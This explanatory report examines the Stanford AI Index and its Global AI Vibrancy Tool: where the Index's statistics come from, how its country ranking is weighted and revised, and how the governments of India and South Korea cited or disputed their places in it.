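# The Stanford AI Index in policy and media: its influence and its critics

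## What the AI Index is and who relies on it

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report of statistics on artificial intelligence. It covers how many AI models companies and universities release, how well those models do on standard tests, how much investors spend on AI, which AI laws governments pass and what the public thinks of the technology. The first edition appeared in December 2017 and the ninth on 13 April 2026. The same team runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an online ranking of 36 countries. Journalists, governments and central-bank economists quote both for figures on how fast AI is advancing or which country is ahead.

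The AI Index began as a supplement to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed and Stanford launched in December 2014. A new panel of experts would reassess the field and its effects on society, typically every five years, for at least a century. Grosz and Stone (2018), two of the study's leaders, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers expected to have several years to prepare the first report. Within months they saw that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that, and the first panel published its report in September 2016. The Index, which Grosz and Stone call a "complementary effort", followed, with yearly reports to fill the time between the larger studies. Its first steering committee consisted of Yoav Shoham, Ray Perrault, Erik Brynjolfsson, Jack Clark,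 John Etchemendy, Terah Lyons and James Manyika.

The AI Index's mission is to give policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data", according to HAI's web page for the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). HAI says on the same page that the team tracks, collates, distills and visualizes data, but does not mention producing it.

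The 2026 edition has nine chapters and more than 370 pages before the appendix. The first chapter, on research and development, covers models, computing power, data centres, patents and talent. The remaining chapters cover, in order, technical performance, responsible AI (including a count of reported incidents), the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

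### Whose numbers they are

Most of the statistics in the AI Index come from outside Stanford. A typical caption reads "Source: Epoch AI, 2026" and then credits the Index for the chart. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits seven organisations for data in its acknowledgements: the research group Epoch AI, the software-hosting site GitHub, the labour-market firm Lightcast, LinkedIn, the investment-data firm Quid, the talent-data firm Zeki, and the consultancy McKinsey. Staff of McKinsey, LinkedIn, Lightcast and Quid are also listed as contributors to the economy chapter. The Stanford team adds some work of its own, such as a framework in the 2026 edition for analysing "AI sovereignty", a state's control over the AI it depends on.

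That caption shows the difference between a primary source and a compiler. The primary source is the organisation that first produced a figure and chose what to count, whom to ask and what to leave out. The compiler selects the figure and republishes it. A writer who cites only the AI Index tells readers where the figure appeared, but not who produced it or how.

The Index's count of "notable" AI models, for example, comes from Epoch AI. For 2025, it stands at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI says the result is not a census. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its database, so totals for past years change from one edition of the Index to the next. The 2026 report now online uses a snapshot dated 22 April,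 nine days after publication, so the year of the edition may not be enough to identify which count was used. "Stanford counted 59 American models" therefore misattributes the count, and Epoch AI is the organization to contact to dispute it.

Crediting a survey figure to its compiler rather than its source can mislead readers about what it means. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a staff note for the US Federal Reserve, compares several estimates of business adoption of AI. National statistical agencies put the American figure at 9.4%, while a survey that Haag labels with the names of both Stanford and McKinsey gives 82% for the region that includes the United States. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks. Much of it comes from sampling. Haag explains that private surveys tend to over-represent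 large firms in AI-intensive industries, while statistical agencies aim for a representative sample that includes many small businesses. A reader who sees the higher figure credited only to "Stanford" would not know about these differences.

### Who cites it, and for what

The richest example in government is the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which the White House published in January 2026. In it, the president's economists consider whether AI could pull some countries ahead of others as the Industrial Revolution did. They conclude that the United States ranks first on most measures, and they end with the administration's policies for keeping it there. They take several figures from the 2025 edition of the Index. The share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, and scores on SWE-bench, a test of computer coding,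 rose from 4% to 72%. Corporate investment in AI was $252 billion worldwide. Private investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China.

They credit primary sources inconsistently. They credit Quid under the chart of private investment by country, but only Stanford for the adoption figure. In the next sentence, they give a Census Bureau figure of about 10% of firms without explaining why the two figures differ so much.

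A few pages before the $109 billion figure, the Council of Economic Advisers puts American private investment in AI in the same year at $94 billion. Both numbers go back to Quid. The lower one came through the website Our World in Data and was probably adjusted for inflation, since the chart beside it also lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a source, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Elsewhere the paper reports that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $470 billion between 2013 and 2024, and cites Haag's note. Haag had credited the 2025 AI Index, which almost certainly got the figure from Quid. The footnote in the White House paper mentions neither Stanford nor Quid.

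Haag had the more detached aim of comparing the AI capacity of advanced economies for readers at a central bank. Haag also handled the material more carefully, naming McKinsey as the source of the adoption data and printing the Vibrancy Tool's scores next to those of three rival indices. Haag warned that the choice and weighting of indicators can distort all four.

India's government has used the Index to promote the country. On 8 February 2026, eight days before a global AI summit opened in New Delhi, its press office published the briefing *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (PIB, 2026). The briefing cites the 2025 Index for the claims that India leads the world in AI hiring, with annual growth of about 33%, and that it ranks in the top three of the Vibrancy Tool. It names no primary source, and its references are all to Indian government pages. The hiring figure most likely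 comes from LinkedIn. The briefing doesn't say which version of the tool the ranking comes from, and Haag's table from four months earlier ranked India fourth.

Press coverage of the Index ranges from detailed reporting to brief mentions. MeriTalk (2026), an American trade outlet that covers government technology, reported the April release with its headline figures: a 2.7% lead for the top US model over its Chinese rival, 5,427 American data centres, and $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025. When HAI released an official Chinese version on 3 September, the reporter Mao Mingjiang covered it in a short article for a Chinese financial daily. *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》* (毛, 2026) repeats the 2.7% figure and adds that AI data centres have 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, citing no primary source for either figure. An Associated Press story dated 15 September, which ABC News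 carried as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), gives no figures from the Index. It mentions "experts and recent reports", including Stanford's, to support its statement that China appears to be erasing the American lead.

### What the citations can show

HAI describes the Index on the programme's home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, as one of the most credible and authoritative sources on AI. It points to coverage in *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, hundreds of academic citations, and references by senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The American references are easy to confirm, and the Indian briefing adds a government that HAI doesn't mention there. HAI's statement names no British or EU document that a reader could look up. The page also collects press mentions, including the Associated Press story with its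 single clause about Stanford, and interviews in which journalists asked HAI's staff for comment. Both are forms of visibility, but a count of mentions gives them the same weight as an article built on the Index's data.

Influence on decisions is harder to establish. A citation shows that a writer knew of the Index and thought its name would carry weight with readers. Showing influence would require evidence that a decision would have gone differently without the Index, such as a draft that changed, a target set from one of its figures, or an official's account of what persuaded them. None of the documents above contains such evidence. The White House economists had an administration's existing policies to support and the Indian press office had a summit to promote, so both could have chosen the figures to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

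Perrault, who has sat on the steering committee from the start, anticipated that people would use the data selectively. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with three of the Index's creators, he said that people who want more government funding have a reason to pick numbers that show underinvestment, while others can pick numbers that show the opposite. The report has hundreds of charts, so both groups have many numbers to choose from.

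The evidence is a little better for the parent study, AI100. Grosz and Stone, who helped lead the study, credit its 2016 report with helping to shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and with an invitation for Stone to speak when Finland's prime minister announced a national AI strategy in 2017. They are describing their own success, so their account should be discounted somewhat, but it connects the report to particular events, which citation counts can't do.

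The Index is still just as useful as a common reference. Clark, who worked at OpenAI when he gave the 2020 interview, said comparing AI systems was a little like comparing cars in an industry that had never standardised horsepower, with one firm advertising "foxpower" and another "flypower". The Index can't standardise the underlying measurements, but it publishes them together every year in roughly the same form. Some of its series go back to 2003. The raw data and charts are free to download, and the licence lets anyone share the report unaltered with credit. The Index also covers a broad range of topics. The Council of Economic Advisers organised its paper around investment, performance and adoption, and found at least one figure for each in the Index. Most ministries and newsrooms would not assemble the same material themselves if they had to get it from seven suppliers.

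### Money, people and independence

HAI calls the Index an "independent initiative". Independence matters, as the introduction to the 2026 edition explains, because organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it. The same concern applies to the Index's own backers.

The 2026 report shows its supporting partners as logos. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a third-party wiki that summarises the report, lists them as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Quid and the Indian technology company Infosys. If this second-hand list is right, the funders include the two organisations with the most notable models in 2025, OpenAI with 20 and Google with 14. Quid would be both a funder and a supplier, with a commercial interest in seeing its investment figures quoted worldwide under a university's name.

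Four of the 18 steering committee members work at companies that develop AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and is also affiliated with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Manyika is at Google and the University of Oxford. Juan Carlos Niebles divides his time between Stanford and Salesforce, and Shoham between Stanford and AI21 Labs. Lyons works at JPMorgan Chase, a bank that uses AI, and is not counted among the four. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) already lists Shoham with AI21 Labs and Manyika with the McKinsey Global Institute, part of the firm whose surveys the Index now republishes. Six of the seven founding members still serve, and several have since changed employers within the industry.

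Outright falsification seems unlikely, because the figures mostly come from other organisations and anyone can check a chart against its source. Selection is a more realistic concern. Someone has to decide which tests of AI models to chart and which results to include in the "top takeaways", and Niebles and Shoham both contributed to the chapter on technical performance. Clark is not listed as a contributor to any chapter.

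The safeguards consist mainly of disclosure. Stanford HAI lists committee members' employers beside their names, cites sources under the charts, releases the data, and discloses the use of ChatGPT and Claude, products of OpenAI and Anthropic, to help edit drafts. Academics outnumber company employees on the committee. The front matter has no rule on when a member must step aside from a topic, and it doesn't say whether funders see drafts. The 2026 edition is nonetheless blunt about the companies closest to it. It reports that developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and it names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the firms that no longer disclose how large their leading models are or how long they trained them.

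## How the AI vibrancy ranking of countries is calculated

Most figures in the AI Index come from other organisations, but the country ranking is Stanford's own work. The AI Index team chose the indicators, set their weights and combined them into one score, which makes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool a composite index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and defines AI vibrancy as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country".

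The ranking uses 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. They mostly measure AI activity, such as publishing papers, rather than impact, and a country can publish thousands of AI papers while few of its businesses use AI. The team considered including the share of businesses that use AI, probably the most direct measure of impact, but dropped it because the available surveys cover too few countries.

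| Pillar | Indicators | What they measure | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, software projects | 28.6% |
| Economy | 10 | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills, migration of workers | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Supercomputers, computing capacity, semiconductor exports, internet speed | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 3 | National strategy, laws passed, mentions in parliament | 11.4% |
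| Responsible AI | 6 | Papers submitted to six conferences | 5.7% |
| Education | 2 | Study programmes taught in English | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 3 | Volume and tone of social media posts | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 1 | Balance of men and women among AI workers | 2.9% |

To qualify for the ranking, a country needed data for at least 70% of the indicators on average over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fell short, but the team included them for their strategic importance and warned readers to treat their results cautiously.

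### From raw figures to a score

Investment comes in dollars and internet speed in megabits per second, so the team first puts every indicator on the same scale. The country with the highest figure gets 100, the country with the lowest gets 0, and the rest fall between them in proportion. If r is a country's raw figure, its rescaled value x is:

x = 100 × (r − lowest r) ÷ (highest r − lowest r)

Each indicator has a weight w between 0 and 10. A country's score p for a pillar is the weighted average of its rescaled indicators:

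p = Σ(w × x) ÷ Σw

The pillars have weights of their own, W, also between 0 and 10. The overall vibrancy score V is the weighted average of the pillar scores:

V = Σ(W × p) ÷ ΣW

A country would score 100 only if it led on every indicator that carries any weight.

A country's score on an indicator can fall even when the country does more, because the score also depends on other countries' results. Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The tool has not yet scored 2025, but if the lowest country is close to zero, the United States would get 100 and China would get 12.4 ÷ 285.9 × 100, or about 4. In 2023 the figures were $67.2 billion and $7.8 billion, which would have given China between 11 and 12. China's score would therefore fall by more than half in two years, even though its investment grew by about 60%, because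 American investment more than quadrupled.

The effect on the final ranking is small. Private investment has 10 of the 63 weight points in the economy pillar, which has 8 of the 35 in the total, so the indicator determines about 3.6% of the overall score. The American lead of more than $270 billion accounts for about 3.5 points. Internet speed has slightly more weight in the overall score than private investment.

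Rescaling this way also pushes the scores of countries behind the leader close together. On the 2025 figures, a country that doubled its private investment from $3 billion to $6 billion would gain about one point on the indicator and 0.04 points overall. Indicators with more evenly spread values, such as internet speed, affect the order in the middle of the table much more. A logarithmic scale, a common remedy for lopsided data, would reduce this problem, but Fattorini and colleagues don't describe using one.

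The investment indicator covers private money that goes into AI startups. It leaves out Chinese state funds and what large companies in either country spend on their own data centres. None of the 42 indicators covers government AI budgets, which Fattorini and colleagues list as a gap in the policy pillar. Counting a hypothetical $50 billion in additional Chinese state money would raise China's score on the investment indicator from 4 to about 22, but its overall score by only 0.6 points. The omission is therefore a much bigger problem for anyone who quotes the 23-to-1 investment ratio as a comparison of national effort than for the ranking itself.

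### Who chose the weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team, described in the abstract of the 2024 paper as the AI Index's "panel of experts", set the weights. Each assigned weights individually, and the team used the median for every indicator and pillar. The paper doesn't name the four or publish their individual weights, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

The weights also combine judgements about importance and data quality. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both pillars low weights because the data were poor. Three indicators with especially thin coverage have a weight of zero, so they appear in the tool without affecting the default ranking. This is a sensible way to handle bad data, but it makes the weights hard to interpret. Responsible AI's weight of 2 reflects what the team could measure, but the sliders for changing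 the weights are labelled as levels of importance.

An earlier version of the paper shows how much the weights matter. The September 2024 version (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) has the same formulas and coverage tables as the November version, but different weights. Research and development had 18% of the total weight in September and 29% in November, while responsible AI fell from 11% to 6%. With the September weights, the United Arab Emirates ranked fourth for 2023 and India fifth. With the November weights, they swapped places, and Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten. China's lead over the United Kingdom grew from 4.5 points to 13. The United States ranked first in both versions, with about 70 points.

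The authors respond to complaints about the weights by saying that users can set their own. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research and one of the authors, promoted this feature when Stanford HAI relaunched the tool in November 2024. This is a good response for analysts, who can change the weights and see whether a country's position holds, but less so for newspaper readers, who see only the default ranking. Users can also remove an indicator by setting its weight to zero, but they cannot add a missing one.

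The team was once more reluctant to publish a default ranking. A page on Roger Swannell's personal website, *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, appears to reproduce an older description of the tool, which called single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky" and potentially "highly subjective or skewed". The designers thought it more responsible to let readers set the parameters. The current tool keeps the sliders but opens with a default ranking.

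Fattorini and colleagues also write that the tool follows best practice in the field, including "thorough robustness checks", and refer readers to their methodology section for details. That section doesn't report any such checks. It mentions sensitivity analysis as a possible future feature that would test how the ranking responds to different ways of filling gaps in the data.

### Filling the gaps

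When a country has no figure for an indicator, the team uses that year's median across all countries. If no country has a figure, the team drops the indicator and shares its weight among the others. This happened to semiconductor exports in 2023, when 38 of the 42 indicators counted towards the ranking.

The rule matters because many figures are missing. In 2023, China had figures for about 35 of the indicators and Japan for about 30. LinkedIn's data on AI hiring, talent and migration covered 25 of the 36 countries. The diversity pillar uses only LinkedIn data, so the other 11 countries all received the same placeholder score for it. Filling gaps with a median moves a country's score towards the middle, which helps weak countries and hurts strong ones.

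The supercomputer counts raise a different problem. They come from Top500, a list of the world's most powerful machines, and cover 27 of the 36 countries. The other nine most likely have no machine on the list. If so, their true count is zero, but the rule gives them the median, so a country with one listed supercomputer could score lower than a country with none. The same may be true of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, for which the tool has 2023 counts for only 15 countries.

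Fattorini and colleagues defend the median as simple and argue that it may introduce less bias than a more elaborate method. They acknowledge its drawbacks, publish the coverage for every country and indicator, and give less weight to many of the indicators with large gaps. The weights for foundation models fell from 9 in the September version to 3 in November, and most of those for LinkedIn's data fell from 9 to 6. Supercomputers kept a weight of 9 and computing capacity kept 10. Lower weights limit the effect of bad estimates, but where a country's absence from a list means it has none, entering zero would have been a better fix.

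### Indicators that stand in for something else

The education pillar is the clearest case of a weak proxy. Its two indicators are the number of AI study programmes taught in English and the proportion taught in English. A German university that teaches AI in German adds nothing to Germany's count, and the United Kingdom has the highest count. The authors acknowledge the language bias, and they cut the pillar's weight from 5 to 2 between September and November. They had tried to collect graduate numbers from national statistical offices, but some of the data were incomplete and some offices didn't reply.

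For responsible AI, the tool counts papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and safety submitted to six academic conferences. This measures how much research a country produces on those subjects, but not whether companies there test their products or protect their users' data. Fattorini and colleagues say that the papers are "not intended to fully represent" a country's record. They kept the pillar to emphasize the subject's importance and to encourage researchers to develop better measures. Those reasons support publishing the data more than they support adding it to a score.

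The policy pillar counts all AI laws equally, whether they restrict AI or fund it. The September version credits the United States with 23 AI laws between 2017 and 2023 and China with three. China has regulated AI largely through rules issued by government agencies, which a count of bills can miss. The pillar also awards 100 points to any country with a national AI strategy, whatever the strategy contains, and zero to any country without one. Under the November weights, having a strategy is worth 4.4 points overall, more than private investment or the number of notable models. The authors say the pillar needs better qualitative and quantitative measures, and they gave it a lower weight for that reason.

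The public opinion pillar uses social media data rather than surveys. The stated reason is that surveys are irregular and their questions change, which is a real obstacle. The pillar has a small weight, and all three of its indicators come from Quid, the firm that also supplies the investment data.

The tool's developers advertise its focus on AI, rather than on technology in general, as an advantage over its rivals. The tool does mostly avoid general measures, but its infrastructure pillar includes internet speed and semiconductor exports. The developers would have liked figures on data centres, which are closer to what AI companies need.

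### Large countries and small ones

The standard ranking uses totals for most indicators, so a large population helps. India, for example, has far more people who could write papers or start software projects than Singapore does. The tool also has a per-person view, which gives a very different order for 2023. Luxembourg comes first with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden are also highlighted as doing well, but China and India are not.

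Even the standard ranking doesn't measure only size. Several economic indicators are rates, such as the share of a country's LinkedIn members who work in AI, and a small country can lead on them. In the tool's separate index of economic competitiveness, which uses nine of the economic indicators, Luxembourg scored 26.25 in 2023 and China scored 27.09. Few people would conclude that their AI industries are similarly strong. The scores are close because the index averages indicators that measure different things.

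In its press release, *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*, Stanford HAI tells readers that they can use either the totals, which the headline uses, or the per-person figures. The totals are more relevant to which countries can build the most advanced systems, and the per-person figures to how prominent AI is within a country.

### How the 2023 ranking changed

That headline put the United Kingdom third, but HAI's next release revised the result. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 24 November 2025) extended the data to 2024. According to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, the new release ranked India seventh and the United Kingdom sixth for 2023. A year earlier, the tool had ranked them fourth and third for 2023.

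| Country | 2023, September 2024 version | 2023, November 2024 version | 2023, as revised in 2025 | 2024, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st (70.78) | 1st (70.06) | not reported | 1st (78.60) |
| China | 2nd (36.41) | 2nd (40.17) | not reported | 2nd (36.95) |
| United Kingdom | 3rd (31.89) | 3rd (27.21) | 6th | 5th (16.64) |
| India | 5th (28.16) | 4th (25.54) | 7th | 3rd (21.59) |
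| South Korea | 7th (24.66) | 7th (20.48) | not reported | 4th (17.24) |

The revision also changes how countries appear to have moved between years. Across the two releases as published, India rises one place and the United Kingdom falls two, but within the 2025 release, India rises four places and the United Kingdom rises one. Financial Express' *India ranks 3rd in Stanford Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reported the climb of four. Comparing years within one release is better because the method is the same for both years, but it means replacing the fourth place that Stanford first announced for India with seventh. Haag's table, published in October 2025, had India fourth, almost certainly because it used the older ranking.

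HAI describes the changes as "refined indicator coverage" and a "streamlined indicator set". AI Spectrum India reports that the team cut the number of indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into a new talent pillar, leaving seven pillars. Its account needs some caution because it mislabels the 2023 and 2024 rankings as 2024 and 2025, although Financial Express also counts seven pillars.

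A change that large could easily move countries several places. The United Kingdom probably lost some of the benefit of its English-language study programmes when education stopped being a separate pillar. Revisions to past years' data by suppliers such as Epoch AI may also have contributed. Without revised scores for each indicator, it isn't possible to say how much of the movement came from the method and how much from new data.

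In June 2026, seven months after the November 2025 release, Stanford HAI's website for the tool still described the old version, with 42 indicators, eight pillars and data up to 2023. Outlook Business printed the 2024 scores beside that old description. The November 2025 release was still the latest in mid-November 2026, so the current rankings cover 2024.

### What the 2024 scores can support

The United States is securely first on totals. Its lead over China in 2024 was 41.65 points, far larger than any shift that the change of weights produced that year. The size of the lead is much less certain. Outlook Business reports a warning from Stanford that the data may miss part of China's AI activity, and a Chinese state institute's index, built from other indicators, gives the United States 78.44 and China 60.49, according to *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). The Stanford scores also don't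 mean that the United States has twice as much AI as China, because each point is only a position between the lowest and highest countries. The apparent fall in China's score from 40.17 to 36.95 can't show a decline because the two figures come from different methods.

China's second place also looks fairly safe, with a lead of 15.36 points over India. India leads South Korea by 4.35 points, and South Korea leads the United Kingdom by 0.60. The change of weights between September and November 2024 moved India by 3.6 points relative to the United Arab Emirates, with no apparent change in the data, so the order of South Korea and the United Kingdom means almost nothing. India's third place is somewhat firmer, but it depends on a method that, when introduced, lowered India's rank for the previous year by three places.

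Fattorini and colleagues gave a similar warning about the 2023 scores, when about 9 points separated third place from tenth. They advised readers to treat ranks below the top few flexibly, and said that future versions would use averages over three or five years to reduce the effect of unusual years. More encouragingly for governments, they said that countries with such close scores can improve their positions through active policy. This is possible, but a government can't tell from the ranking alone whether a move of two or three places came from its policy or from a change in Stanford's formula.

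## How governments use and contest their rankings

### India's third place

On 24 November 2025, Stanford released the ranking that put India third. Three weeks later, a syndicated story published by NDTV, *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025), presented the ranking as new and dated it to Sunday 14 December. The story relies on a chart by Visual Capitalist, a website that turns data into graphics. Its scores are correct, but it attributes a warning about global inequality to "the report" without making clear whether Stanford or Visual Capitalist wrote it. It also replaces "vibrancy" with "competitiveness", which is confusing because Stanford's tool contains a separate index of economic competitiveness.

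Five weeks later the ranking came up at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated a panel that included Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, and Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). News reports disagree about whether Georgieva or Bremmer put India in a second tier. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw was rejecting a statement by Georgieva, while NDTV (2026) attributes the label to Bremmer.

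The transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026) supports NDTV's account. Georgieva introduced the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and said she would sort countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She mentioned India only as one of several emerging economies with comparative strengths. Bremmer, the moderator, told Vaishnaw that India was "clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about". Later in the session, Saudi Arabia's investment minister claimed the first category for his country too, and Georgieva replied that she had put neither country in the second. NDTV reports that she afterwards called the episode a "small hiccup" and said the moderator had been speculating. Vaishnaw was therefore disputing Bremmer's remark about categories Georgieva had described on stage, and the IMF's published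 scores played little part in the dispute.

Vaishnaw answered that he didn't know the IMF's criteria, but that Stanford placed India third for AI penetration, preparedness and talent. He then said India was second for talent. Only "talent" fits the ranking well, since the 2025 release has a talent pillar with India in the top three. "Preparedness" is the IMF's word, and Fattorini and colleagues contrast their tool with the IMF's index, which they describe as covering readiness to adopt AI. "Penetration" sounds like the spread of AI through the economy, which the tool doesn't measure. The nearest indicator, "relative AI skill penetration", uses LinkedIn data on its members' skills. Vaishnaw probably applied India's overall third place to all three terms.

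Business Standard printed all three terms without comparing them with Stanford's. The Indian government's account, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), presents the minister's side of the argument as the result.

The ministry had cited Stanford in response to an IMF ranking before. In November 2024, two members of parliament asked whether India ranked 80th of 174 countries on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, and what the government's reaction was. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, neither confirmed nor disputed the rank in his written reply, *AI Preparedness Index* (India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2024). He wrote that "the most reliable ranking in AI" placed India among the top countries. He cited Stanford for India's first place in AI skill penetration and its place in the top four for vibrancy, and GitHub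 for India's 24.19% share of projects, then listed many government programmes. He did not explain why he considered Stanford's ranking more reliable than the IMF's.

Both ranks can be right because they measure different things. Stanford's standard ranking favours populous countries. The IMF looks at infrastructure, skills, the spread of technology through the economy, and regulation, and Georgieva told the Davos panel that China is too big to rank very high on such a measure. The same applies to India, which is also held back by a much lower average income. India could defend itself better with the IMF's own data. A World Bank blog post lists it among seven low- and lower-middle-income countries whose preparedness scores are significantly above what the complexity of their economies predicts.

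### South Korea's missing models

South Korea went further and got a figure changed. It disputed a count of AI models, which a government can check name by name.

The vibrancy tool has separate indicators for notable models and foundation models. A notable model is one on Epoch AI's hand-picked list. Stanford HAI assigns it to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author working at an institution there, so a joint project can count for two countries. A large general-purpose model counts as a foundation model whether or not it is distinguished. To count foundation models, the AI Index used Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue that Stanford researchers compile.

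The 2024 edition listed 109 foundation models released in 2023 from the United States, 20 from China, 8 from the United Kingdom and none from South Korea (The Asia Business Daily, 2024). Its list of notable models included two from Egypt but none from South Korea. Ha Jung-woo, who headed two AI centres at the South Korean internet company Naver, objected online two days later. He said that Naver's HyperCLOVA had nearly 100 citations and an interface that let developers use it, and that many other major models around the world were also missing (Lee, 2024). South Korea's science ministry also disputed the finding and named models from Naver, LG and Samsung.

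Ha had a stake in the matter, since his employer had made one of the missing models and he went on to call for much stronger government support for AI. But he was right about the foundation model count, because every foundation model belongs in it. The Index had warned that Korean and Chinese models might be missing, though The Asia Business Daily's article omits the warning. The list of notable models is harder to dispute, because someone has to judge which models belong on it.

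The 2025 AI Index listed one notable South Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5. In the original 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) listed five, behind 50 for the United States and 30 for China. South Korea's science ministry publicised the result at once. In The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026), the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says government support "is already producing results" and repeats the goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The article also mentions findings of low private investment and a net loss of AI workers.

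On 23 April, ten days after publication, the ministry announced that the report had left out some models and that Stanford would raise the count to eight after a check the ministry had requested. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists all eight: four from LG and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver. Five came from a government project to build domestic foundation models, so the ministry was also seeking recognition for its own programme.

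Stanford published the correction. The report now online lists eight South Korean models, but the American and Chinese counts also rose, to 59 and 35. Stanford HAI's web chapter, *Research and Development*, gives the same American and Chinese figures. A footnote dates the new data to the day before the ministry's announcement but mentions neither the earlier counts nor the Korean request. News reports of the correction covered only the Korean increase. The Asia Business Daily compared the new Korean count with the old American and Chinese counts of 50 and 30, and DigitalToday (2026) gave no figures for other countries.

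There is good reason to think this was an ordinary correction. The models exist, Korean experts had complained about omissions two years earlier, and Epoch AI, a small American organisation that picks models by hand, will probably overlook some whose makers publish mainly in Korean. The same update raised the American count by nine and the Chinese count by five, so Epoch AI was evidently adding models from other countries too.

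The less flattering interpretation is that governments that complain get better numbers. South Korea's count rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the United States and 17% for China. A ministry has an incentive to report missing models but not models that don't belong, and countries whose officials never check the list stay undercounted. Whether a model is "notable" is also partly a matter of opinion, which leaves more room for persuasion than a count of patents would. DigitalToday and The Asia Business Daily don't say how many models the ministry proposed, whether Epoch AI rejected any, or which three were new.

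The wider update makes the first explanation more likely for the eight models. The process still favours governments with the staff and the motive to use it, and Stanford could reduce that advantage by publishing each request with Epoch AI's decision. Little was at stake in this case, since South Korea ranked third before and after the change. If the lowest country has no notable models, the change would raise South Korea's score on notable models, one indicator in the vibrancy ranking, from 10 to about 14 out of 100.

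By August the ministry was citing the Index's data supplier directly. It announced on 11 August that Epoch AI had listed models by all four teams remaining in the government project: Motif-3, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2 250B. The law firm Shin & Kim's client note *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) says that the AI Index uses these listings as a main indicator and that only the United States, China and South Korea had any for 2026 so far. The ministry called the result evidence of world-class competitiveness.

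The head of the AI Index, Sha Sajadieh, was more reserved a month later. She told 김 (2026), in *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*, that South Korea belonged to the leading group in AI overall, with strengths in patents, chips and robotics, but that its language models had not reached the top of the global benchmarks the Index follows. She also said that the Index alone can't establish how competitive South Korea is, because it doesn't rank countries overall. That is true of the annual report, but her team also runs the vibrancy tool, which does rank them overall. Officials who quote "Stanford" rarely say whether they mean the report or the tool.

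### Why the indexes disagree

India could choose between third and 80th because several organisations rank countries on AI, and their results often differ. To measure how much, *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indexes, calculating the correlation between the scores of each pair for the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and a negative figure means that countries that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

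The average was 0.47 for five indexes and 0.33 once he added two newer ones on governance and responsibility. Stanford's vibrancy scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the index by the British news company Tortoise Media, 0.32 with the IMF's, and −0.44 with the Global Index on Responsible AI. His ranks for four countries give an idea of the spread:

| Index | Main subject | Countries | India | China | Estonia | United States |
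|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford vibrancy | AI activity | 36 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Tortoise Media | Research, talent, commerce | 83 | 10 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Oxford Insights | AI in public services | 183 | 45 | 23 | 21 | 1 |
| IMF | Preparedness for AI | 191 | 65 | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| OECD Going Digital | Digital economy | 44 | 25 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| AGILE | AI governance | 40 | 34 | 1 | not ranked | 2 |
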